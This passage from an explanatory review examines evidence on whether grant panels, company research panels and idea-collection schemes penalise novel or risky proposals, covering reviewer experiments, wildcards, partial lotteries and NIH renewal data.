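Open discussion could have other effects, because panel members hear arguments as well as numbers. *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review* (Oxley, 2025) draws on observations of 75 panels at five funders and interviews with 82 panel members. Individual panel members tended to weigh a proposal's faults more heavily than its potential, and discussion usually strengthened this tendency. Low success rates made it worse, because panel members came to see their job as eliminating applications. The study had no comparison group that scored the same proposals without discussion.

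### Risks against strengths

Giving more weight to faults would matter for novel work if a visible risk cancelled the credit for a new idea. *Peer review* offers some evidence from an experiment in which 605 experienced reviewers scored short summaries of imaginary proposals, written in the style of an NIH reviewer presenting an application to colleagues. Everyone scored a summary with no weaknesses and one with a moderate risk in the scientific approach, the applicant's inexperience, or both. All the summaries described the proposal's innovation in the same terms.

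Sixty-five per cent of reviewers scored the summary with the risky applicant worse than the one without weaknesses. The share rose to 79% for the summary with the risky approach and 88% for the one with both risks. Scores varied more between reviewers when a summary contained more risk. A personality test meant to measure reviewers' risk tolerance did not predict their overall scores.

The experimenters never varied the proposals' strengths, so their finding that risks predicted scores more strongly depends on how each reviewer happened to rate those strengths. A risky approach seems to have removed the credit for innovation but not for significance, or how much the research matters. For the summary without weaknesses, rating the innovation one point worse multiplied the odds of a worse overall score by 2.24. For the summary with a risky approach, the published coefficients imply a multiplier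 of about 0.85 (2.24 × 0.38), so a better innovation rating no longer went with a better overall score. The multiplier for significance fell only from 3.5 to 3.2.

This doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong to care about risk. The summaries also described the risks more precisely than the benefits, so reviewers may have responded to the more specific information. In one, the risk was that toxic effects in the first stage would prevent the rest of the project from going ahead, while the benefit was described only as a "high potential for translational impact". Only about one in twenty of the scientists invited completed the experiment.

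### How much the proposal text matters

The Dutch Research Council tested whether reviewers need the full proposal. If the text doesn't affect the scores, its novelty might not affect them much either.

The experiment took place in the first round of a 2018 competition for early-career grants of 800,000 euros in the social sciences and humanities. The council recruited 41 extra panel members alongside its 58 regular ones, and the extra members' scores did not affect the awards. Half of the extra members read full applications, while the other half read only the applicant's CV and a one-paragraph summary of the research.

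The researchers took pairs of applications and checked how often an extra member and a regular member agreed on which was better. Extra members who had read the full proposals agreed with the regular members 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.2% for those who had not. Chance could easily produce a difference this large (p = 0.43), but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

The panel members also gave the proposed research and the applicant separate scores. On the research score, two people who had read the full proposals agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53.4% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

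Such weak agreement still leaves room for a large novelty penalty. If every reviewer marks down novel work, their scores move together, so the amount of agreement limits how large a shared penalty can be. For scores that follow a bell curve, two reviewers whose scores have a correlation of $\rho$ agree on a pair with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

Agreement of 53.4% therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11. If novelty were the only thing the reviewers agreed about, a proposal one standard deviation more novel than another could lose up to $\sqrt{0.11}$, or 0.33, standard deviations of a single reviewer's score. The main published estimate of the penalty from the medical school is 0.77 points on scores with a standard deviation of 2.6, or 0.30 standard deviations. Reviewers could impose a penalty that large even if they agreed only slightly more often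 than chance.

The Dutch reviewers who did not get the full text could still see the main idea in the summary, which may be enough to recognise a proposal as novel. They also knew who the applicants were. In a competition with anonymous applicants, like the medical school's, reviewers have little besides the text, so it should matter more.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose three reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 10. The first gets 7, 7 and 7, and the second gets 10, 9 and 2. Both average 7, so a funder that ranks by averages treats them as equal, even though two reviewers thought the second was outstanding.

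Averaging favours agreement when the cut-off is high. Three scores out of 10 can't average 9 if any of them is below 7. A proposal with one score of 2 can't average more than 7.3, even if both other reviewers give it a 10. When a funder can support only a few proposals, one strong objection therefore works almost like a veto. *Choose Your Moments* cites Jerrim and Vries (2020), who found that one negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from around 55% to around 25%, even when the other reviews were very good.

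Sharing the scores would also break the tie. The reviewer who gave the 10 would see scores of 2 and 9, both lower. The one who gave the 2 would see two higher scores, and the one who gave the 9 would see one of each. If they revised their scores as Lane and colleagues' full sample did, the average would fall by about 0.1, to 6.9. Other rules would give different results:

| Rule | 7, 7, 7 | 10, 9, 2 | Preferred proposal |
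|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7 | 7 | Neither |
| Average after sharing scores | 7 | 6.9 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Lowest score | 7 | 2 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Middle score (median) | 7 | 9 | 10, 9, 2 |
| Highest score | 7 | 10 | 10, 9, 2 |
| Average, with ties going to the wider spread | 7 | 7 | 10, 9, 2 |

### Scientists' taste for disagreement

*Choose Your Moments* reports an experiment on which rule for combining scores scientists would prefer. The experimenters asked 313 biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants to rank sets of four projects for funding. The titles and abstracts came from real grants, but the experimenters gave each project thirty randomly varied scores from an imaginary panel. If the researchers cared only about averages, the spread of the scores would not affect their choices.

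Raising a project's average score by one standard deviation increased its chance of selection by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33%. Among projects with equal averages, raising the variance of the scores by one standard deviation added 1.8 percentage points. The researchers therefore favoured some disagreement among reviewers, but gave it only about a tenth of the weight they gave the average. The paper also describes this as giving up 0.1 points of average score for one extra unit of variance. That figure matches the ratio of the standardised coefficients, so it probably refers to standard deviations, not points on the scale.

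The researchers did not favor projects whose scores were split between high and low. They also gave low and high scores roughly equal weight, unlike the reviewers in Lane and colleagues' full sample. But their task was different, because they chose between projects using other people's scores and had no score of their own to defend or revise.

People who worked close to a project's topic valued disagreement more, giving it about 16% of the weight they gave the average, while people far from the topic gave it almost none. This gap appeared among participants who said they always opened the abstracts but not among those who rarely or never did, which suggests the difference came from understanding the project.

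Another 250 researchers chose four projects out of ten, then had to drop one after an imaginary budget cut. The project they dropped tended to have more varied scores than the ones they kept. When the budget grew instead, they showed no preference for adding projects with varied scores. So a tighter budget seems to reduce tolerance for disagreement among reviewers, but a larger budget may not increase it.

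The authors then applied these preferences to scores from their own experiment and earlier ones, including Lane and colleagues' competitions. Using all the researchers' preferences would change the outcome for about 5% of projects, and using the specialists' preferences would change it for about 10%. In both of Lane and colleagues' competitions, a project with more varied scores would have replaced the lowest-ranked funded project. The authors point out that a funder could get much of the effect just by using variance to break ties.

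Only 9.2% of the researchers invited to the two studies completed them, and they were spending imaginary money. Their preferences also don't show that disputed projects turn out better. A bonus for disagreement wouldn't necessarily help novel work, either. In the medical school competition, it would have left most of the novelty penalty in place, because scores varied no more for novel proposals than for others. The reviewers in *Peer review* disagreed more about risky proposals, so risky work might gain more from such a bonus than novel work.

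### Letting one reviewer choose

Some funders let a single reviewer get a proposal funded whatever the others think, a right they call a golden ticket or wildcard. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) lists the Villum Foundation in Denmark and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany among these funders. The US National Science Foundation has been working on a version, but Feliciani knew of no public report on its progress as of October 2025.

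The Villum Experiment, which the Villum Foundation has run since 2017, offers 1 to 2 million Danish kroner for up to two years of research on unconventional ideas in science and technology. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, three members of a 21-person panel rate each anonymous application independently. Each reviewer can also cast one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives one.

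Reviewers who vote before knowing the others' scores aren't influenced by them, but may use their vote on a proposal that would have won anyway. Voting after a discussion can avoid that waste, but Feliciani points out that reviewers may then hesitate to back a project everyone else dislikes. The Danish scheme has reviewers vote before they see the scores, accepting the risk of wasted votes to keep their judgments independent.

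So far, the evidence on results comes from grant holders. In *Fun and less fun funding* (Kjær and Høg, 2023), recipients of these grants found the conditions less intrusive than those of ordinary grants. Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions*, which summarises the 24 interviews, concludes that the scheme generally succeeds in promoting risky, novel research. However, people who won such a grant are likely to think well of it, and they weren't compared with similar applicants who missed out. The interviews also can't separate the effect of the decisive vote from that of anonymous review or generous conditions. The Villum Foundation has commissioned a broader evaluation, and Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* includes how far the scheme generates original research among its questions but gives no results.

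Even a careful evaluation of wildcards will have few cases to study. With 21 reviewers, at most 21 applications a year can receive a decisive vote, and some of those would win without it. Feliciani expects it to take many years to collect enough cases to measure the effect.

Wildcards are better suited to proposals that reviewers disagree about than to proposals that they all mark down. The proposal with scores of 10, 9 and 2 has an obvious supporter. A novel proposal that every reviewer marks down by a point is less likely to be anyone's favourite, so it may never receive a vote. Feliciani suggests that a funder that mainly wants to support risky, novel research might do better with a separate panel for novelty or with a lottery.

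### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers screen out weak proposals and a random draw selects from some of the rest. In 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation added a lottery to Experiment!, its programme for daring research ideas, while its jury continued to select other projects directly. Walsweer explains in *Give Chance a Chance* that the foundation hoped the draw would help very creative projects whose promise reviewers fail to see.

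The foundation later compared the projects chosen by lot with those chosen by the jury. Their results were very similar, including publications, patents and effects on careers, according to *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, published by DORA, an initiative to reform research assessment. This suggests that the jury could not easily pick out the better projects among those that had passed an initial selection, but the comparison did not cover the proposals that reviewers had already rejected.

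Similar averages could still hide a difference in rare breakthroughs. The Volkswagen Foundation's *High level of acceptance for project selection by lot* also warns that publications are a limited measure, because they often appear long after the funding ends and may not reflect what others learn from a failed project. The accompanying research therefore relied mainly on surveys of grant holders. Knoke, writing for the foundation, reports that the lottery made the group of grant holders more diverse, which is different from making their research more novel.

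The Austrian Science Fund, Austria's main public funder of basic research, has also used a partial lottery. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* evaluated the scheme and found that awards were less closely related to applicants' past citations than in ordinary project funding. A lottery can therefore reduce the advantage of an established record, which may help newcomers whether or not their ideas are novel.

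How much a lottery helps novel proposals depends on how many proposals enter the draw. Suppose a funder receives 150 proposals and draws lots among the top 45 to make 12 awards. Suppose reviewers also take 0.8 points off a fairly novel proposal's score, as the medical school's main estimate implies, and average scores vary as they did there. A proposal that would otherwise have ranked 10th falls to about 26th. It would get no award under a strict ranking, but the lottery gives it a 27% chance of one. A proposal that would have ranked 30th falls to about 58th and never enters the draw. The lottery removes the penalty among proposals in the draw, but reviewers' scores still determine which proposals enter it.

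### Changing the instructions

Funders can also tell reviewers what to look for, which takes little effort. The Villum Foundation asks its panel to emphasise potential high-risk, high-reward breakthroughs. The Independent Research Fund Denmark has put originality and innovation at the top of its assessment criteria, according to Omnibus' *The good, original idea is now what matters most*. These statements of what the funders want don't show whether reviewers' scores changed.

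The wording of the scoring scale may matter as much as a general request that reviewers value originality. Oxley found that panel members focused more on faults when the instructions reserved the top score for faultless proposals. Under such a scale, a reviewer who values originality can still mark down an original proposal, because a new method usually leaves some questions open. A funder could instead define the top score by what a project might achieve, and test the change by giving the old and new wording to different reviewers of the same proposals.

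## Company project panels and innovation contests

In companies, the experts who judge research proposals often work with the applicants, and the company usually wants results it can use itself. Either of these differences from grant competitions might change how novel proposals fare.

### An engineering firm's research panels

In *Evaluating novelty* (2017), Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues analysed all 556 applications for internal research money at a large engineering consultancy from 2006 to 2008. They used records of past decisions, so proposals were not randomly assigned to panels. Any employee could apply. Eight panels, each with its own budget, chose which applications to fund. Each panel had a chair and at least three other members, all senior managers or engineers honoured for technical excellence. The projects were small, with the average one funded in 2008 receiving less than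 $25,000. Most aimed to develop things like new engineering procedures or simulations, not products.

The study measured success as the share of the requested money that a panel awarded. Panels fully funded 244 applicants, partly funded 186 and gave 126 nothing. The average share was 61%. Unlike the medical school's reviewers, panel members knew who had applied. They also saw colleagues' comments on each proposal, and the firm posted their decisions on its intranet.

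Criscuolo and colleagues adapted the keyword measure of novelty from the medical school competition. They drew 574 keywords from profiles in which 3,131 employees described their skills, and counted a pair of keywords as new if it had never appeared in those profiles. This measures novelty to the firm, so a combination that is routine elsewhere can count as novel. The share of new pairs averaged 23%, with a maximum of 70%.

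The profiles date from the time of the research. If some of the decisions came earlier, employees who won money may already have added their new skills to their profiles, which would make funded projects look less novel than they were when the panels saw them.

Funding rose with novelty and then fell. If $x$ is the share of new pairs, novelty changes a project's predicted support by

$$2.21x - 4.32x^2,$$

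which peaks at $x = 2.21/(2 \times 4.32)$, or about 26%. About 39% of the projects lay beyond the peak. The formula does not give the award directly, because the model lets support run below zero and above one while an award can't. A rough conversion, using a bell curve that reproduces the observed numbers of full and zero awards, gives the middle column of this table in percentage points of the money requested. The last column applies the same conversion to the effect of a heavier workload, discussed below.

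| Share of new keyword pairs | Award compared with the peak | Change in award when the panel's workload is one standard deviation heavier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | −17 |
| 14% (25th percentile) | −2 | −8 |
| 26% (peak) | 0 | −6 |
| 38% (90th percentile) | −2 | −8 |
| 50% | −9 | −14 |

For about two-thirds of the projects (between the 25th and 90th percentiles), novelty made a difference of only about two points. By the same conversion, an applicant who asked for twice as much money lost about 15 points. The most novel project would get about 29 points less than one at the peak. But only about 55 projects had more than 38% new pairs, so the steep part of the curve depends on few cases and on the choice of a quadratic formula.

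The position of the peak also depends on the keyword list. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a longer list of 828 keywords, the curve again bent downwards, but its coefficients put the peak at about 50%. Some movement is natural, because rarer keywords probably produce more unseen pairs. The article doesn't give the range of novelty on the longer list, so it is hard to tell how many projects were past that peak.

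The panels may have had good reasons for giving the most novel projects less funding. A project unlike anything the firm's engineers know may also be unlikely to produce something the firm can sell. One person involved in allocating the money asked, "Why research something that we'll never actually be able to implement?" Criscuolo and colleagues did not observe what the funded projects achieved, and they say they cannot judge whether the panels' choices helped or harmed the firm. Their results show a penalty for the most novel projects but do not establish that the penalty was a bias.

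### Busy panels and mixed panels

Reading an unfamiliar proposal takes time, so Criscuolo and colleagues predicted that busy panels would favor conventional projects. They measured workload as the total length of the other proposals a panel considered at the same meeting. Panels judged an average of 44 proposals at a time, and as many as 118.

The coefficients show that a heavier workload reduced awards at every level of novelty. Highly novel projects lost more than moderately novel ones, but the least novel projects lost at least as much as the highly novel ones, so busy panels seem to have favoured moderately novel projects. The authors conclude that the prediction held, but these results support a narrower claim.

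The paper also reports that the peak moves towards less novel projects when panels are busy. In the full model, it falls from 44% to 33% for applicants who did not share an office with any panel member. But for the 54% of applications where a panel member worked in the applicant's office, the same coefficients imply a rise from 15% to 22%. In the simpler model that tests workload alone, the peak hardly moves (26% to 28%).

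Better evidence that attention matters comes from a panel that handled 267 of the proposals, where the researchers knew when each one came up in the meeting. Novel projects did worse the later they came up. Panel members may have had less patience for unfamiliar ideas as they tired, but the article does not describe how the firm set the order, and the firm may have left difficult cases until the end.

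Panels with more diverse expertise were also more favourable to novelty. The authors measured diversity by grouping the firm's keywords into 19 areas of engineering and calculating how much panel members' skills differed across them. Their full model implies that a panel one standard deviation more diverse than average gave more to projects with over 38% new pairs, roughly the most novel tenth, and less to most of the others. This fits Ayoubi and Pezzoni's suggestion that funders add reviewers from other disciplines. However, the estimates are only just statistically significant by the usual test, and they again depend on the few most novel projects.

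Conventional projects received more money when a panel member came from the applicant's own office, but this advantage disappeared at about 33% new pairs. Criscuolo and colleagues had expected a local colleague to be especially helpful to novel projects, by explaining an odd idea to the rest of the panel. They suggest that panel members may fear accusations of favouritism, compete with nearby colleagues for money, or worry about their reputation if an unusual local project fails. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so the pattern may be due to chance.

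### A drug company looking for transformational ideas

Unlike the engineering firm, one of the world's largest drug companies asked its panels to favour novelty, in an internal competition meant to find ideas that its ordinary research process would reject. Krieger and Nanda (2021) describe the competition in *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?* The organisers told them that the company's scientists were often quick to dismiss high-risk, high-reward ideas. Most of the scientists had trained in academic laboratories, where people value skill at finding flaws in an argument.

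The competition started with 165 applications. After initial screening and peer review, twelve teams presented their projects online in August 2020 to a panel of eight company leaders and one outside academic. Four teams would each win about $2 million and 18 months to develop their idea.

Krieger and Nanda surveyed employees who watched the presentations. The audience scored each project from 1 to 5 on five attributes, and the company specified how much each attribute should count. If $T$ is transformational potential, $F$ feasibility, $M$ the team, $B$ breadth of application and $P$ the time needed for a first prototype (with a higher score for a quicker one), the overall score is

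$$S = \frac{3T + 2F + 2M + B + P}{9}.$$

At the end of each session of four projects, the audience also divided an imaginary $100 among the projects, with their own overall scores on the screen. The researchers collected 503 evaluations from 141 session participants, of whom 61 also divided the money. The survey took place during a real selection process, but the researchers did not vary how novel the projects were, so it was not an experiment on novelty.

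Consider two projects with the same overall score:

| | Transformational potential | Feasibility | Team | Breadth | Time to prototype | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold project | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.67 |
| Safe project | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.67 |

If people divided the money in proportion to their overall scores, these two would get equal amounts. Krieger and Nanda used that rule to predict each allocation and looked for patterns in the departures from it. People gave much more to their favourites than the rule predicted. In about 45% of cases, a project's rank among the four also differed from the rank implied by the same person's scores.

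Projects with uneven scores tended to receive less money. The reduction was largest when a project scored high on transformational potential and low on time to prototype. Each extra point in the difference (potential minus time to prototype) reduced the amount a project received by about $2.40 (standard error 0.97). The difference is 3 for the bold project and −1 for the safe one, so the bold one would get about $9.50 less, although the company's formula rates them equally. The average project received $25.

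With the overall score held constant, an extra point for transformational potential lowered the allocation by $1.2 (standard error 1.5), which is indistinguishable from no change, so these estimates do not show that people disliked transformational ideas as such. An extra point for feasibility added $2.5 (standard error 1.5), which is suggestive at best. *Scoring and Funding Breakthrough Ideas* (Krieger, Nanda and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the paper, emphasizes execution, describing evaluators as giving related attributes more weight than the company proposed, which put bolder projects at a disadvantage.

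"Transformational potential" also differs from the share of new keyword pairs. The company defined it as being creative, non-standard and able to open new lines of research, so it combines novelty with value, and each person scored it by their own opinion. A project that seemed merely strange to someone could score low. The study therefore can't detect a penalty on novel ideas whose potential the audience failed to see.

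The audience may also have had a better rule than the company's formula, which adds the two kinds of score together. Expected value, as calculated in the Belgian trial, is value multiplied by likelihood. Multiplying potential by feasibility gives 5 × 2 = 10 for the bold project and 3 × 4 = 12 for the safe one. Five-point ratings are not real values or probabilities, so these products prove little, but they show how sensible people could mark down uneven projects without prejudice against bold ones. Krieger and Nanda acknowledge that favouring balanced projects may be rational in some settings. They have no data on how any of the projects turned out.

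The real panel seems to have been less cautious than the audience. Three of its four winners were among the audience's top four by overall score. The other ranked ninth of twelve overall but third for transformational potential, which suggests that the panel gave that extra weight. One project is weak evidence, and the twelve finalists had already passed a review that counted transformational potential three times.

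Drug company employees who rated themselves experts on a project's topic scored it about 0.3 to 0.4 points out of 5 higher than others did, whereas specialists at the medical school gave lower scores than other evaluators. The employees knew who was presenting and may have wanted money for their own field. The medical school is the better test of how expertise affects scores because it used random assignment and anonymity, but company panels are usually more like the drug company's audience.

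### Suggestions that nobody considers

Both companies looked at every proposal that reached their panels, but organisations that invite ideas from the public often can't. Piezunka and Dahlander (2015) studied this situation in *Distant Search, Narrow Attention*, using records from a company that sells software for collecting suggestions. The records cover more than 105,000 suggestions from outsiders to 922 organisations, including city governments and firms in 14 industries.

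Piezunka and Dahlander used text and network analysis to estimate how unfamiliar each suggestion was to the organisation that received it. Organisations paid less attention to unfamiliar suggestions, and the disadvantage grew as more suggestions arrived, a build-up the researchers call crowding. Crowding undermines a common reason for asking outsiders, which is to hear ideas that employees would not think of.

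In INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, Piezunka compares reviewing suggestions to returning from holiday to a full inbox, when most people answer the easy messages first. He adds that people in many organisations are under pressure to act on a fixed percentage of suggestions, and that the quickest way to meet such a target is to pick those that require little change.

The data come from records rather than an experiment, so crowding may not be the whole cause. Organisations that attract thousands of suggestions are probably larger and better known than others, and may be more resistant to change regardless of how many suggestions they receive.

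There is also an arithmetical reason to expect the same pattern, even if readers are never tired or hurried. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and readers score unfamiliar suggestions half a standard deviation lower than familiar ones. An organisation that accepts half of the familiar suggestions will accept 31% of the unfamiliar ones. If it receives so many suggestions that it can accept only 1% of the familiar ones, it will accept 0.24% of the unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar suggestion's chance of acceptance falls from about three-fifths of a familiar one's to about a quarter, although the penalty has not changed. The same arithmetic applies to a grant agency whose success rate falls.

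An organisation can therefore have a low acceptance rate for unfamiliar ideas either because it reads fewer of them or because it rejects more of those it reads. If it reads 80% of familiar suggestions and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and accepts 10% of whatever it reads, it accepts 8% of all familiar suggestions and 2% of all unfamiliar ones, even though its readers treat both kinds the same. Another organisation would have the same acceptance rates if it read 80% of both kinds but accepted 10% of the familiar suggestions it read and only 2.5% of the unfamiliar ones.

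The first organisation would gain nothing from new scoring instructions, because its readers' scores are already fair. It needs more readers or fewer suggestions, or it could pick some of the suggestions for full reading at random. The second organisation would reject the same ideas even with more readers, so it would have to change its criteria or its judges. A partial lottery like the one the Volkswagen Foundation used can help a proposal that reviewers have read and underrated, but it can help an unread proposal only if the draw takes place before the reading.

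Acceptance records alone can't distinguish these cases. An organisation could find out by requiring staff to read a random sample of suggestions in full, then comparing acceptance rates for the familiar and unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar suggestions were accepted as often as familiar ones, the problem would be a lack of attention.

Most of the researchers' practical advice concerns evaluators' attention. INSEAD Knowledge recommends seeking perhaps 100 ideas from very different contributors instead of 10,000 from anyone, and reconsidering quotas for acting on them. Criscuolo and colleagues suggest that firms limit the flow of projects to each panel, for example by holding a meeting when a batch is full instead of on a fixed date. Both changes would give evaluators more time for each idea. However, an organisation that invites fewer ideas may never receive the best one, and neither study measured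 how often that happens.

### Different shapes from different ranges

The studies report conflicting relationships between novelty and success. They also measured different things, and some of their designs support stronger conclusions than others.

| Study | Kind of evidence | Measure of novelty | Result for more novel ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Field experiment, with random assignment of reviewers but not of novelty | Keyword pairs new to PubMed | Scores rise slightly, then fall |
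| Lane and colleagues | Field experiments in two competitions, with random variation in the scores shown to reviewers | None | Not tested |
| Criscuolo and colleagues | Records of past decisions | Keyword pairs new to the firm | Funding rises, then falls |
| Krieger and Nanda | Survey during a real selection | Audience's own rating of transformational potential | No clear effect by itself; less money when execution looks weak |
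| Piezunka and Dahlander | Records of past decisions | Unfamiliarity to the organisation | Attention falls, and falls more when suggestions are numerous |

None of these studies randomly varied the novelty of the proposals. An experimenter could do so by writing two versions of a proposal that differ only in how familiar the approach is, but it would be hard to keep their quality equal.

The two studies that count keyword pairs both find a peak, at about 12% new pairs in the medical school's competition and about 26% in the engineering firm. These percentages are not comparable, because PubMed covers millions of articles and so few pairs of medical keywords are new to it, whereas a few thousand short staff profiles leave many ordinary pairs unused. But each peak is close to the average for its pool, which was 16% at the medical school and 23% at the firm. Judges may like some novelty, or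 they may be most comfortable with proposals that resemble the others in front of them, in which case their preference would shift if the pool changed.

A curve like this can also look like no relationship. Across the engineering firm's 556 applications, the simple correlation between novelty and the share of money awarded was 0.02, because the rise on one side of the peak cancelled the fall on the other. A straight-line analysis would probably have found that novelty helped applicants if the firm had received only the more conventional half of its proposals, and that it hurt them if the firm had received only the most novel fifth.

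## Renewal of grants at the US National Institutes of Health

Reviewers may mark down a novel proposal only because they expect it to fail. To distinguish a dislike of novelty from a dislike of risk, researchers need to measure novelty and risk separately for the same projects. Azoulay and Greenblatt did this for the R01, NIH's standard grant for scientists who run their own laboratories. An R01 typically lasts three or four years. Its holder can then compete for another period of funding, and the review panel can consider what the first period produced.

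NIH does not release its unfunded applications, so Azoulay and Greenblatt studied which funded projects won renewal. Their data cover 37,222 scientists and 103,164 funding periods, or cycles, from 1980 to 2015. NIH renewed 45.2% of these cycles. They identified the papers from each cycle through the acknowledgments that NIH requires scientists to include, and left out cycles that produced no papers.

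### Four signs of risk

The authors could not read the applications, so they inferred a project's riskiness from its papers, using four measures.

The measure of extreme outcomes is the gap in citation percentile between a grant cycle's most cited and least cited papers. If the most cited paper is at the 95th percentile for papers of its age and the least cited is at the 20th, the gap is 75 points. The rationale is that risky research produces both highly cited and rarely cited papers.

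A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the earlier research it drew on, and as consolidating existing knowledge if they cite both. The study used the rank of each cycle's most disruptive paper.

Pivoting, which averaged about 74%, is the share of keyword pairs in a cycle's papers that the scientist had not used in the previous five years. A scientist who moves into a new field may lack the skills or the reputation to succeed there. Standing out, which averaged 81%, is the share of pairs that appear in no other grant summary from the same panel and institute that year. A scientist who studies what no colleague is studying risks being ignored.

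The regressions compare cycles whose scientists had similar ages, degrees, past citations and past NIH funding. They also control for the scientist's sex, the university's NIH funding, the grant's year and length, and the panel and institute that handled it. The table gives renewal rates in percentage points, relative to cycles with middling risk.

| Measure | Lowest-risk group | Highest-risk group | Gap | Gap when output is also held equal |
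|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Disruptiveness | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

These gaps are differences in percentage points, although the paper prints them with a per cent sign. The 9.5-point gap is about a fifth of the usual renewal rate. The penalty appears across NIH's institutes and has stayed fairly stable over time.

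For three of the measures, the groups are the lowest and highest tenth of cycles. For disruptiveness, the groups depend instead on how papers rank against everything in PubMed that year. Few cycles have a most disruptive paper in PubMed's bottom tenth, so the lowest group is probably small, and its standard error is two to three times those of the other lowest groups. Most of the 11.1-point gap comes from this group. The most disruptive cycles did better than those just below them.

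"Output" in the last column means the number of papers and the standing of the journals that published them. It isn't obvious whether output should be held equal. Panels reward productive laboratories, and productive scientists may take more or fewer risks than others, so ignoring output could distort the comparison. But a project's riskiness may itself lead to fewer papers, and then holding output equal removes part of the effect being measured. The paper reports results both ways. The penalty for pivoting is the only one that grows when output is held equal, and the penalty for the most disruptive group disappears.

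### Novelty went with more renewals

Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty as the share of a grant cycle's keyword pairs that had first appeared in PubMed within the preceding three years. NIH renewed the more novel cycles more often, and this advantage was about as large as the penalty for riskier cycles. Adding novelty to the regressions barely changed the penalties for risk.

The result also holds under other measures of novelty. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020), in *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science*, had judged novelty by the age of keywords. When Azoulay and Greenblatt used the average age of keyword pairs, newer work again did better. The pairs averaged 25.6 years old in renewed cycles and 28.3 in the others. A measure based on new two-word phrases in titles and abstracts gave a similar result.

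This seems to contradict the result of the medical school competition, where the most novel proposals scored worst. But Boudreau and colleagues counted only pairs that had never occurred before, whereas the NIH measure includes pairs that other laboratories introduced up to three years earlier. A scientist who joins a fast-growing new field therefore counts as novel, even if many others are doing the same. The finding still holds when the measure includes only pairs from the past year, so the popularity of new fields may not fully explain it.

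The range of novelty differs too. Only about 8% of pairs were new in the average NIH cycle, even on this looser definition, whereas scores in the medical school competition peaked when about 12% were new. If NIH reviewers have similar tastes, most R01 projects may fall in the range where scores rise with novelty. NIH panels had also already approved these projects, and by the time of renewal they could see that the new ideas had led to publications.

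Reviewers can reward novelty and penalise risk at the same time because proposals often have one without the other. Azoulay and Greenblatt give the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who proposed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. This idea contradicted decades of medical opinion but was straightforward to test. They looked for the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some to show that it caused stomach inflammation. Reviewers also had an explicit reason to give credit for new ideas, because innovation was one of NIH's review criteria, but no criterion gave credit for risk.

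### A steeper penalty in more novel work

The authors also report that the penalty for risk is steeper in more novel areas. A project can gain from novelty and still lose more for each added bit of risk. The estimates for pivoting show how. If $v$ is the share of keyword pairs new to the scientist, the predicted renewal rate changes by

$$-0.160\,v$$

for the less novel half of cycles, and by

$$0.092 - 0.252\,v$$

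for the more novel half. The next table applies these formulas at the average amount of pivoting and at one standard deviation below and above it. It gives the results in percentage points, relative to a less novel cycle with 60% new pairs.

| Pairs new to the scientist | Less novel half | More novel half | Advantage of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | +3.7 | 3.7 |
| 74% | −2.2 | +0.2 | 2.4 |
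| 88% | −4.5 | −3.4 | 1.1 |

Novel cycles do better than the others in every row, but they lose 7.1 points across this range, compared with 4.5 for the others. Scientists get credit for new work mainly when they stay close to what they did before.

The evidence for a steeper penalty is strong only for pivoting and, among the most novel cycles, for standing out. The extra penalty for extreme outcomes is small when the authors split the cycles at the median, and it disappears when they look at the most novel quarter, tenth or twentieth. For disruptiveness, they find no clear difference at any cut-off. The measures of pivoting and standing out use keyword pairs, as the novelty measure does, so they partly overlap with it. The basic penalties for both remain when the authors drop keywords and pairs less than ten years old, which partly addresses this concern.

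Azoulay and Greenblatt have since changed how their abstract describes the penalty in novel areas, from "magnified" in the 2025 version to the weaker "tends to be sharper", which fits the mixed results better.

### Whether the penalty is too large

Renewing fewer risky grants might be sensible. Besides a public agency's need to show steady results, the paper notes that scientists can be overconfident about their own projects, and that a higher bar for risky work may screen out failures that would teach little. But the paper also gives two reasons to think that NIH goes too far.

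Funders learn more from trying a line of research when its value is highly uncertain, so the authors argue that funders should tolerate more risk in new areas and from new people. The authors find the opposite. Some novel work faces a steeper penalty, and scientists in their first R01 cycle are penalized more for risk than others are. Their penalty for standing out is about 1.8 times as steep.

However, reviewers might penalise newcomers more heavily even if they had no objection to risk itself. A panel that knows little about a scientist has to rely more on the latest results. A wide spread of citations means that at least one paper did poorly, and reviewers may hold that against a newcomer more than against someone with twenty years of good work.

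The other reason is that, among renewed cycles, patents cited papers from the riskier cycles more often. The group that pivoted most received about 2.2 times as many patent citations as the group that pivoted least, or 2.4 times with output held equal. The ratio was 4.4 for disruptiveness, falling to 1.4 with equal output, and 1.8 for standing out, falling to 1.5. For extreme outcomes, the direction reversed when output was held equal, with the ratio falling from 1.8 to 0.6.

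The paper draws on the economist Gary Becker's argument about discrimination. If a panel holds one group to a higher standard, the members of that group who pass should do better on average than those who pass from other groups. Riskier grants did better by most of these estimates, so they may have been held to a higher standard.

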